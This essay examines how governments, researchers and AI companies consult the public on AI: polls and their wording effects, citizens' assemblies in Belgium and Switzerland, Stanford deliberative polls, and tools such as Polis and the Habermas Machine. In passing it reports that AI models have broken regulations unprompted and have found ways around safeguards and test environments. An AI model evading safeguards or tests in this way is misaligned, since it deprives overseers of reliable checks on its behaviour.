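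The extra months also let people respond to events. Several submissions to the People's Consultation discussed the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had deactivated the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police. Whether an AI company should have to report such a user is a specific and important question, and nobody could have raised this case in October. Open calls are good for finding arguments like this one and groups that officials had not realised a policy would affect, and a single submission can be enough to reveal either.

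That makes the sorting of answers important. The Canadian government used four companies' AI models to group the answers into themes, with human checks to ensure that at least 90% went into the right category. An error rate of 10% would misplace about 6,460 answers, which could hide a theme that only 50 people raised, though it would hardly affect one raised by thousands.

The published summary also hid how much people disagreed. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that the summary reports a strong emphasis on attracting talent without making clear who, or how many people, held this view. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the summary with the experts' own reports. Some experts had wanted regulation quickly and others had warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms, but the summary presented trust and safety as a goal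 that everyone shared. Geist relied on AI summaries too, so the comparison is not conclusive, but anyone can check it because the government had published all the experts' reports. Scassa thinks governments should always publish the underlying material this promptly.

### What polls on AI risk measure

A poll measures how common an answer is, including among people who would never write to a ministry.

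In the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly and under tighter control. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. British opinion looks similar. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports a King's College London survey in which two-thirds favoured close regulation of AI companies, even if it slowed innovation.

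The words "even if" are meant to make people weigh a cost. But if 64% of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, many of them would see slower development as a benefit. A tougher test is to name a cost that people mind, such as losing ground to China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* did so in February 2026, and voters still chose rules. Yet in September, most respondents to a YouGov survey thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Many people evidently want both safety and the lead, and a poll can't show which they would give up in a real emergency.

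### How the wording changes the answer

Three American pollsters asked about human extinction or survival within about four months of one another, and the results look contradictory.

| Pollster and date | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
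| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |

The 33% comes from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) and the 27% from Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Opinion may have moved a little between the polls, and The Argument, a magazine, surveyed only registered voters, but most of the gap surely comes from differences in the questions. A person can be concerned about a disaster they think has a 2% chance of happening, which seems quite reasonable when the disaster is extinction. The Quinnipiac figure therefore doesn't mean that 73% of Americans expect a catastrophe. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of American attitudes, gives a much calmer picture, concluding that most people disagree with the idea that AI will take over the world.

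Answers about stopping AI vary even more. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should have to demonstrate control over AI smarter than people before they build it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for powerful AI, only 30% wanted to stop development until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow it down. In the YouGov survey, very few wanted to stop AI completely. The polls asked about different systems and also offered different choices. The institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asked people to agree or disagree, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement. Its respondents backed three different requirements at almost the same rate, from 82% to 86%, which suggests that many were expressing a general wish for control rather than judging each proposal.

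Small changes in wording don't always matter. In April 2023 YouGov split its respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The first group got no arguments, the second got the case for a pause, and the third got both sides. Support was 58%, 61% and 60% respectively. The options people can choose from and what they take the question to be about seem to matter more.

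Polls about AI are hard to interpret partly because respondents may understand the term differently. In 2025 Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes AI-assisted follow-up interviews with 500 adults, which suggested that people had different kinds of AI in mind when they answered. Someone thinking of a map app and someone thinking of a machine that replaces them can give opposite answers even if they agree about both technologies.

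Polls are more reliable for following change, provided the pollster keeps the wording the same. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center. It was already 50% a year earlier, so the latest increase is small enough that it could be due to chance (Pew Research Center, 2026).

### Concern and salience

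People can worry about AI without making it a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two.

The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives a higher figure for salience. Shortly before the November elections, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. This placed it 11th of 16 issues, with the economy first at 84%. Some of the difference from The Argument's 6% may reflect the rise in salience over the summer, but Pew also let people call any number of issues "very important", whereas The Argument allowed only two.

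An issue can have low salience even when people's views on it are clear and sincere. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, and if both parties seem equally bad, the issue can't help anyone decide how to vote. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press that he had no way to control what happened. In a poll about voting, that kind of resignation can easily look like indifference.

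Salience still matters for policy, because politicians can ignore a worry that changes few votes. People also tend to have thought less about issues they rank low, so their views may change quickly when something happens. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's results with Jain, feared that it would take a crisis to make AI salient. Low salience is therefore a reason to consult people early, but also to give them information and time before treating their answers as settled.

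Neither a call for comment nor a poll involves deliberation. People who submit comments may have thought hard about the issue but usually never hear an opponent's reply, and most poll respondents answer within seconds. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, takes a middle course by briefing people before asking for their views. For example, its questionnaire tells them that some AI programs have broken regulations without being instructed to. This fills some gaps in respondents' knowledge, but they can't question the briefing or discuss it with anyone, so it still falls short of deliberation.

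### Could anyone establish "strong public buy-in"?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". Judging whether the second condition is met requires knowing what the public would accept. More than 50,000 people soon signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety.

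The statement doesn't specify which countries' publics count toward strong public buy-in, how large a majority it requires, or who would measure it.

At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute (2025) released its own poll of American adults, in which just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Only 5% favoured the existing course of fast, unregulated development, according to the organisers' summary quoted below plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). These answers are decent evidence that buy-in was missing in 2025. They can't show whether people would agree to superintelligence once scientists thought it safe, because the poll was taken when scientists plainly didn't. Respondents also preferred to have scientific bodies and government regulators decide, rather than AI companies. Some might accept the scientists'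 verdict, which would make the second condition easy to meet, but nobody has good evidence on that.

A poll could test public buy-in cheaply and in many countries at once. But support for stopping AI can range from 30% to 82% depending on the question and the answer choices, so whoever writes the question has a lot of power over the result. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on the wording and the required majority years ahead, and by having several pollsters repeat the question over many months, but the polls would still record people's quick answers.

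A referendum has more authority, because all voters can take part and a campaign gives them some reason to learn about the issue. But the United States, where many of the leading companies are based, has no provision for a national referendum. Voters may also use a referendum to punish a government, as many Italians probably did in 2011. And a vote in one country would not record the consent of people elsewhere, who would face the same danger if the technology went wrong.

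A deliberative process, such as a randomly selected panel, comes closest to showing what people would accept once they understood the choice. But a hundred well-informed people can't consent on behalf of millions who never heard the arguments. Their conclusion is a prediction of what the public would think, and the public might not agree.

The methods would work better together. Panels in several countries could draft the question and the conditions, pollsters could then measure how widely people accept them, and countries that hold referendums could put the result to a vote. This would take years, which would be a serious objection for most AI decisions. But under the statement, the ban stays in place until the public agrees, so a slow process delays superintelligence rather than letting companies build it without approval.

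The required majority should probably be well above half, because people might be unable to reverse their decision once superintelligence existed. Patients in a medical trial, by contrast, can withdraw their consent, and voters can vote out a government. A government that adopted the statement's test would be wise to set the threshold before anyone knew the results.

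## Citizens' assemblies and other randomly selected panels on AI

By October 2023, governments and other organisers had run more than 700 citizens' assemblies and similar panels, according to OECD figures in DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. Since then, Belgium has held an assembly on AI, a Swiss university has held another, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run deliberative polls on the subject. They show fairly well how to recruit ordinary people and help them discuss AI, but they have been much less useful on catastrophic risk, mainly because nobody asked the members about it.

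| Panel | Members | Who chose the subject | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, February–April 2024 | 60 | Foreign ministry | How AI should develop in Europe |
| United States, October 2025 | 202 nationally and 52 in Colorado | Stanford lab | Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | University AI centre | AI in general |
| United States and India, November 2025 | 503 | Stanford lab and six companies | AI agents |

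### Setting the question

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. By this standard, an assembly could usefully be asked how sure a company should be that it can control a model before releasing it, but not how likely we are to lose control of AI.

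Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, chose AI as the theme of the citizens' panel held as part of the country's presidency of the Council of the EU. It asked members how they viewed the future development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities they saw, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers wanted a broad vision because detailed technical advice could soon be obsolete, according to the Belgian presidency's final report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) reports that the organisers left the scope open so that members could raise whatever they thought important.

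Answering an open question takes time. The Belgian members covered nine subjects in six days and admitted they had not reached a fully developed view on one of them, the economy and the balance of power. They suggested a separate panel on that subject.

Stanford's October poll had a much narrower subject. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. Legislators can use answers about a specific law, but this agenda excluded loss of control and even chatbots.

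### Choosing the members

Most assemblies select their members by lot in two stages. The organisers invite people picked at random, then draw the members from those who accept.

The Belgian organisers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 acceptances and chose 60 people. The Swiss organisers sent 7,000 letters inviting people to complete a survey and, if they wished, volunteer for the assembly. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 people completed the survey, 177 of them volunteered and 40 took part. About one in 14 people invited in Belgium was willing to attend, compared with one in 40 in Switzerland.

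Some events called assemblies work differently. A "stakeholder assembly" in Edinburgh in spring 2026 brought together 99 people, many of them from government, the health service, finance and universities. Its recommendations included a permanent British citizens' assembly on AI with randomly selected members, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

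Random selection alone does not guarantee a varied panel, because panels are small. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly selected panel of 40 has about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of including nobody from that group. It has a further 27% chance of including exactly one member, who may find it hard to speak up alone.

| Group's share of the population | Chance that a panel of 40 has nobody from it | Panel of 60 | Panel of 150 |
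|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 55% | 22% |
| 5% | 13% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% | Almost zero |

About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy after discussions that included AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

A population also contains many small groups. If ten unrelated traits each occur in 5% of people, a random panel of 40 has about a 75% chance of missing at least one of them.

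Quotas solve this for any trait that the organisers measure. If they reserve two of the 40 places for the 5% group, the chance of leaving it out falls to zero. German speakers make up less than 1% of Belgium's population, and the organisers there wanted two on the panel, so they sent 200 extra letters to German-speaking towns. They also reserved about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 24, and sent half of the letters to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who tend to accept less often.

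The Belgian panel still had too few people with less education. The organisers wanted 22% of members not to have completed upper secondary school, but the final figure was 17%. People with higher education made up 47% of the panel, against a target of 41%.

Quotas can't correct for which members of a group accept the invitation. If people in the 5% group accept half as often as everyone else, they make up only 2.6% of the volunteers, and the chance that a simple draw of 40 misses them rises from 13% to 35%. A quota would restore their number to two, but both would still be people who liked the idea of spending several days discussing AI, and they may think differently from those in their group who turned the invitation down.

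In Switzerland, the people who volunteered for the assembly differed from those who answered the survey. University graduates made up 44% of survey respondents and 49% of volunteers, and the weighted draw reduced their share to 37.5% of the assembly. People on the right of the political scale fell from 11% of respondents to 7% of volunteers, and the draw raised their share only to 8%. The canton of Vaud, where EPFL has its main campus, supplied 17% of respondents but 27% of volunteers, presumably because residents had less far to travel.

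The Swiss also had to complete the survey online, whereas Belgians could register by post or telephone. An online-only survey can exclude people who avoid the internet, a group with an obvious stake in an assembly on AI. EPFL suspects that the technical topic put off people who felt they knew too little about AI.

Neither country set a quota for opinions about AI, although South Korea had balanced its nuclear panel by opinion on the reactors. EPFL could easily have done the same, because the survey had already asked the volunteers what they thought of AI. Its report compares the volunteers' education and politics with those of other respondents, but not their views on AI. People who were enthusiastic or worried about AI may therefore have been over-represented.

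A panel's small size also limits what its vote can show about public opinion. Even a perfectly random panel of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a vote of 24 to 16 would not establish that most of the population agreed.

### From the briefing to the vote

The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health, defence, recruitment and the media. Members wrote down questions, and experts answered them the next day. At the second weekend, members rotated between small-group discussions of themes they had chosen, and questioned more experts and a minister. At the third, other experts criticised the members' draft, and the members then revised it and voted.

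The Swiss assembly started with a lecture by Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, on the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament then talked about regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. On the second day, members heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, a technology policy association. The members then grouped their concerns into eight clusters and reduced these to five issues.

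Facilitators ran the discussions in both countries, partly to stop confident speakers from dominating. The Swiss members agreed on rules for listening and speaking time, and did an exercise on inequalities within the group. Belgian members could speak their own languages throughout. Child care, hotel rooms and a €320 payment helped people stay, and only three of the 60 dropped out. Still, one member abstained from a vote despite agreeing with the text, because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

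Drafting in small groups makes the problem of small numbers worse. The Swiss assembly split into five groups, each responsible for one issue, so about eight people worked on each set of proposals. A random group of eight has a 66% chance of containing nobody from a given 5% of the population. The full assembly then debated and amended the proposals, but members who see a draft only in the final session are more likely to adjust its wording than to rethink it. In Belgium, members rotated between groups, which gave more people a say earlier.

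Belgium's members voted on each message separately and approved all nine almost unanimously. Their report also records objections, which is good practice. One member thought that making AI developers pay for pollution would mainly punish research, and another asked why they should pay when developers of other communication software did not. The near-unanimity is less impressive, since few people would vote against a message such as "help people without replacing them".

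### What the panels said about catastrophic risk

Loss of control was not on the Belgian panel's agenda, though members were free to raise it. Many arrived with fears about AI, according to an organiser quoted by Wetherall-Grujić, and the panel's report opens with a member's poem comparing AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. But none of the report's nine messages concerns AI that escapes human control.

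Some of the messages come close. The members worried that a few mostly foreign companies held too much power over AI and that such monopolies could endanger democracy. They wanted the EU to lead efforts towards global agreements like those on nuclear weapons and landmines, and to start with willing countries rather than wait for everyone.

They also wanted people to stay involved throughout any important decision that uses AI, especially in medicine. They were more permissive on defence, where they could accept a machine making a decision if people had controlled its inputs and data and remained responsible for any mistakes. These conditions would offer little protection against a system that its operators could no longer stop.

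The panel disagreed most with existing policy over deepfakes, which members were surprised to find the EU's AI Act treated as low risk. According to Press Club Brussels, they also thought EU policy neglected AI's effect on the environment. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, between the panel's first and second weekends, so the panel's advice came too late to change it.

The Swiss case is more puzzling, because 63% of the 734 people surveyed beforehand were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and about 40% picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, judging from its share of all the answers. Only privacy and, narrowly, ethics and transparency ranked higher.

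The assembly then made 20 proposals, none of them devoted to the problem. Members asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, an independent audit body and a task force on cybercrime. Only the preamble, which draws on members' spontaneous remarks at the end, mentions control. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", it calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

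Several explanations are possible. EPFL's description of the talks does not mention loss of control. The members may have felt that Switzerland could do little about it. They also set aside one of their eight clusters as a separate issue, but EPFL doesn't identify it. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) suggests that "existential fatigue" leads people to disengage from dangers that seem remote. The paper offers no data, and the idea fits the Swiss survey poorly, since four in ten respondents had made the issue a priority before anyone prompted them to discuss it.

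Companies helped set the agenda for Stanford's poll on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Before the poll, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said the companies would gather feedback on questions the industry was considering. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will build agents.

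*People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, found that participants in the United States and India liked the idea of AI agents for routine, low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. These are sensible views about consumer products, but they have little bearing on whether companies should automate AI research.

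The lab has run other AI deliberations, including one in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information and several with Meta on chatbots. Judging by the titles in its *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, none was specifically about catastrophic risk, so the lack of recommendations on that risk is poor evidence that informed citizens don't care about it.

### Briefing people when experts disagree

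The hardest problem in designing an assembly would be deciding how much time to give catastrophic risk, because no amount is neutral. Some experts think that people could lose control of AI within years, while others think the idea is speculation. Organisers who leave the topic out in effect side with the sceptics, but giving it a whole day suggests to members that it deserves one.

| How organisers choose speakers and materials | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
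|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers pick the experts | Switzerland | Quick and coherent | Members don't know whom they haven't heard |
| Members ask, experts answer | Belgium | Members influence the topics | People can't ask about arguments they have never met |
| Outside groups vet the materials | Stanford's poll on AI agents | Catches errors and slanted wording | The result depends on who does the vetting |
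| Opposing sides write their own cases | South Korea's nuclear panel | Each view gets its best advocates | It needs clearly defined sides |
| Time in proportion to expert opinion | None of these panels | Fringe views don't get equal time | Someone has to decide who counts as an expert |

Belgium's 15 demonstrations of what AI can do gave the members a framework, probably a favourable one, even though its method sounds the most democratic. Its organisers had argued against an opening lecture on AI and its challenges because they thought it would impose a framework.

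The organisers also kept the workings of the technology out of the discussions, reasoning that citizens' expertise is social and human. This was reasonable for a debate about schools or deepfakes, but to judge an argument about loss of control, members need to know at least that developers train AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully explain what the models do. The panel seems to have noticed this gap, because it recommended that the public learn where an AI system's data comes from and how developers train it.

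South Korea let each side present its own case, which worked well with two camps and two options. Experts on AI are divided in more than two ways. Some may think loss of control is likely soon, others that it is possible but distant, and others that it is a distraction from harm AI is already doing. A debate between two sides would leave out at least one of these positions. Organisers could instead invite three or four experts to make short statements and reply to one another. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, describes something similar in *Navigating the Future of AI*, where "panels of competing experts" answered participants' questions about chatbots.

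Dividing the time in proportion to expert opinion would avoid giving a tiny minority half the day, but it relies on a fair count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Of those whose region is known, 43% were in North America and only two were in Africa. Nine worked for leading AI companies. An organiser who drew speakers from those companies, or from African universities, might get a very different balance of opinion. A majority of experts can also be wrong about something that has never happened. Showing members such a survey, including who took part, would be better than letting it decide the timetable.

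A good briefing would also separate what experts agree has happened from what they think it means. Landemore and Tang note that AI models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments. Organisers could describe one such incident in detail and ask each expert to check the description. The experts could then argue about whether it was an early sign of losing control or an engineering fault that developers can fix, and explain what evidence would change their minds. The members would then decide how cautious companies should be while the experts still disagree. This is a question about values, and members could answer it without deciding which experts were right.

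The order and content of a briefing may affect the result. A controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues, summarised on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, found that participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 over the three weekends, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The Swiss members also came to view AI more favourably. Neither assembly had a comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the demonstrations and lectures. A briefing that opened with dangers might well push people the other way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) looked for this effect with surveys before and after a Harvard book talk on existential risk.

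One Belgian result is especially hard to interpret. Agreement that AI threatens employment dropped from 2.9 to 1.5, yet the same people wrote a message warning of unemployment, lower pay and threats to many professions. Perhaps they had become confident that governments could manage these problems, or perhaps the scores reflected goodwill after an enjoyable few weekends more than beliefs about AI.

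Most assemblies are too small to test different briefings on randomly chosen groups. The results of two 40-person assemblies would have to differ by about 22 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, compared with about 9 points for a deliberative poll of 503 people split in half. Both figures are minimums because participants influence one another during discussion. It would make sense to test the briefings in a large deliberative poll and then use the best version in an assembly. Stanford's October poll also had control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, which help separate the effect of taking part from the effect of that month's news.

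### How organisers can steer the result

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' juries to oversee the safety of human-level AI and argues that random selection protects a panel against capture. Random selection does keep campaigners from packing the panel, but the organisers still choose the question, the speakers and the facilitators, and often write the final report.

The Swiss assembly shows why this matters. The EPFL AI Center organised and hosted it, funded it jointly with a foundation, and supplied the main speaker. Members then proposed, among other things, lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. There is no sign that anyone pressured them, and universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey, at 57%. Still, members had learned about Swiss AI projects from a professor whose university stood to benefit.

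As precautions, EPFL handed the design and facilitation to Demoscan, an association that specialises in assemblies, and left the wording of the proposals as the members had approved it. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That is reassuring about the tone of the event, but it can't show whether any arguments were left out, because people notice a speaker who pushes them towards a conclusion much more easily than they notice that a speaker is missing.

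Belgium's panel had an oversight committee of specialists in AI, public participation and government. The committee met four times, discussed the design with the organisers, and could send observers. But it also had to promote the panel, which gave it a reason to play down any faults. Brussels has a similar arrangement for its autumn 2026 climate assembly, in which about 65 residents are discussing responsible digital technology. According to Hannaert (2026), *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, a group of experts checks the quality of the content and the process. The group also advises the members and helps to analyse their proposals, so it is partly checking its own work.

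In the poll on AI agents, outside organisations and academics vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Some of them also served as experts in the live sessions, and one, the Collective Intelligence Project, was already advising the companies' forum. Even perfect vetting would have had a limited effect, because it applied to the answers to questions that interested the industry.

Landemore and Tang argue that safety evaluators hired by an AI company, using risk thresholds the company defined, cannot reassure its rivals. A panel on the pace of AI development would have the same problem if a company or a single government ran it, no matter how fairly the organizer treated the members.

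Repeating a panel under different organisers is a good check, because two sets of organisers are less likely to have steered people to the same conclusions. Both could still have left out the same subject. Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, found that many of the Belgian panel's messages echoed those of the People's Panel on AI, held in Britain in November 2023. Salathé hopes to extend the Swiss assembly to the whole country, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. The results would be more convincing if someone other than EPFL ran the next one.

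Within a single panel, the most useful safeguard would be to let critics of the organisers help choose the speakers and let members call their own witnesses. Organisers could also publish the briefing materials and the names of experts who declined to attend. Before the final vote, they could show members a list of the wider public's stated worries. In Switzerland, that would have meant asking the 40 members whether they intended to make no proposal on uncontrollable AI.

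## Online consultation run by AI companies or with AI tools

The Swiss assembly on AI had 40 members, whereas an online consultation can collect answers from thousands of people within days. No organiser can read and weigh that many answers unaided, so software has to combine them. Some tools count votes on statements that participants write, while others use an AI model to write a statement or summary on the participants' behalf.

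### How Polis finds agreement

Polis, the tool that Taiwan used when deciding how to regulate Uber, counts votes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how their software works:

1. The organiser asks a broad question, and participants answer in short statements.
2. Participants see one another's statements one at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply.
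3. The software puts the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, a pass as 0 and disagreement as −1. If someone hasn't seen a statement, the software fills the gap with that statement's average.
4. It finds the two voting patterns that best tell people apart and uses them as the axes of a map. People who vote alike appear close together.
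5. It divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates people most cleanly.
6. It gives each statement a score that is high only if all the groups tend to agree with it.

Polis calculates the score by estimating the chance that a member of each group would agree with the statement, then multiplying the groups' estimates together. Each estimate is (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2), so it is one half for a group that hasn't voted yet.

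Suppose that 98 people in group A and 18 people in group B vote on three invented statements.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts should test powerful models before release | 89 (0.90) | 15 (0.80) | 90% | 0.72 |
| Companies should stop training new models for a year | 97 (0.98) | 3 (0.20) | 86% | 0.20 |
| Companies should report serious accidents to the government | 79 (0.80) | 18 (0.95) | 84% | 0.76 |

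Reporting accidents has the least support overall but the highest score. Stopping for a year would easily win an ordinary vote, yet it scores only 0.20 because most of group B opposes it. Small and colleagues designed the score to protect minorities from the majority, but it also gives a small group something close to a veto, because group B's 18 voters affect the score as much as group A's 98. If employees of AI companies all voted the same way, the software might treat them as a group and give a low score to any rule they opposed.

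Scores from different consultations are hard to compare because they depend on the number of groups. If 80% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five.

Nearly 2,000 people took part in the Uber consultation, and about 100 wrote statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software dropped anyone who had voted fewer than seven times, which left 98 statements and 1,238 people. These participants formed two groups, one that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. The groups disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners, but both thought taxis could improve and wanted Uber drivers to carry liability insurance. A pollster with a fixed list of questions could easily have missed the agreement on insurance, because they would have had to think of asking about it beforehand.

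The map simplifies people's views a great deal. In the Uber case, its two axes captured about 28% of the variation in votes. In newer versions of Polis, a statement with 80% agreement is 16 times as likely to come up next as one with 20%, other things being equal. This makes good use of people's time, but an unpopular warning may collect few votes.

Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis works poorly for ranking and for narrow yes-or-no questions. Many decisions about advanced AI risks are narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether governments should halt the development of superintelligence. Polis is better suited to finding conditions that a panel or a poll could then put to people.

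Some critics doubt that Polis finds consensus. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, describes a Dutch civic association that dropped the tool after one experiment because its leader saw no connection between the statements on which people had supposedly reached consensus. Polis analyses votes, not the meaning of the statements, so it cannot check whether they fit together. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, calls such platforms an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys. Polis's own makers, at The Computational Democracy Project, warn of "the danger of engineering false consensus". "Overlap" would be more accurate than "consensus", because two groups can support a rule for opposite reasons and may disagree as soon as someone has to apply it. Still, officials are much better informed if they know where opinions overlap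 than if they only have people's comments.

### Group statements written by AI

Polis can select only from sentences that participants have typed. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described a system in *Science* that writes new ones. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that public decisions should rest on free and reasoned discussion.

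People in Britain, usually in groups of five, each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafted several possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and showed the group the winning statement. Members then wrote criticisms, and the system produced a revised statement.

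Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, group members preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its share of the group. A repeat of the exercise with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population produced similar results.

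A preference of 56% is fairly modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the experiment doesn't show that AI outperforms a trained facilitator. Members also never spoke to one another, and nobody checked their facts. If a whole group misunderstood how developers train AI, the system could produce a clear and popular statement of that misunderstanding. This matters more for loss of control, which most people know very little about, than for the voting age.

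The system also aims for statements that people will endorse, and a statement can win endorsement by being vague. Connor worries that language models will produce "widely acceptable, generic statements" that only look like agreement. A simple check would be to ask participants what each statement rules out. If supporters of faster AI development and supporters of a ban both think a statement backs them, it hasn't resolved their disagreement.

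Another approach is to write several statements instead of one. Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues asked 100 Americans how far chatbots should adapt their answers to each user, then used a language model to write five statements that together covered the range of opinion. Of 100 people, 93 felt that one of the five represented them mostly or perfectly. Using several statements keeps disagreements visible, which would help a government that needs to know who would oppose a rule as well as how many would support it.

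The largest recent test in an American city combined Polis with AI. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on ideas for the city's future, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the results. More than 2,000 ideas had at least 80% support. This is an encouraging sign of common ground, but a city cannot act on that many ideas at once, and the votes gave officials little help in choosing between them.

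### What companies have asked the public

AI companies have used most of these methods, usually with a partner.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | How organisers combined the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality | Small-group online deliberation and surveys |
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which AI risks to put first | A survey to which people could add their own items |
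| Anthropic and Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | Polis |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | How chatbots should treat users | Small-group online deliberation and surveys |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | How AI models should behave | Comparison with the company's existing rules |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Hopes and worries about AI | An AI model sorted interviews into categories |

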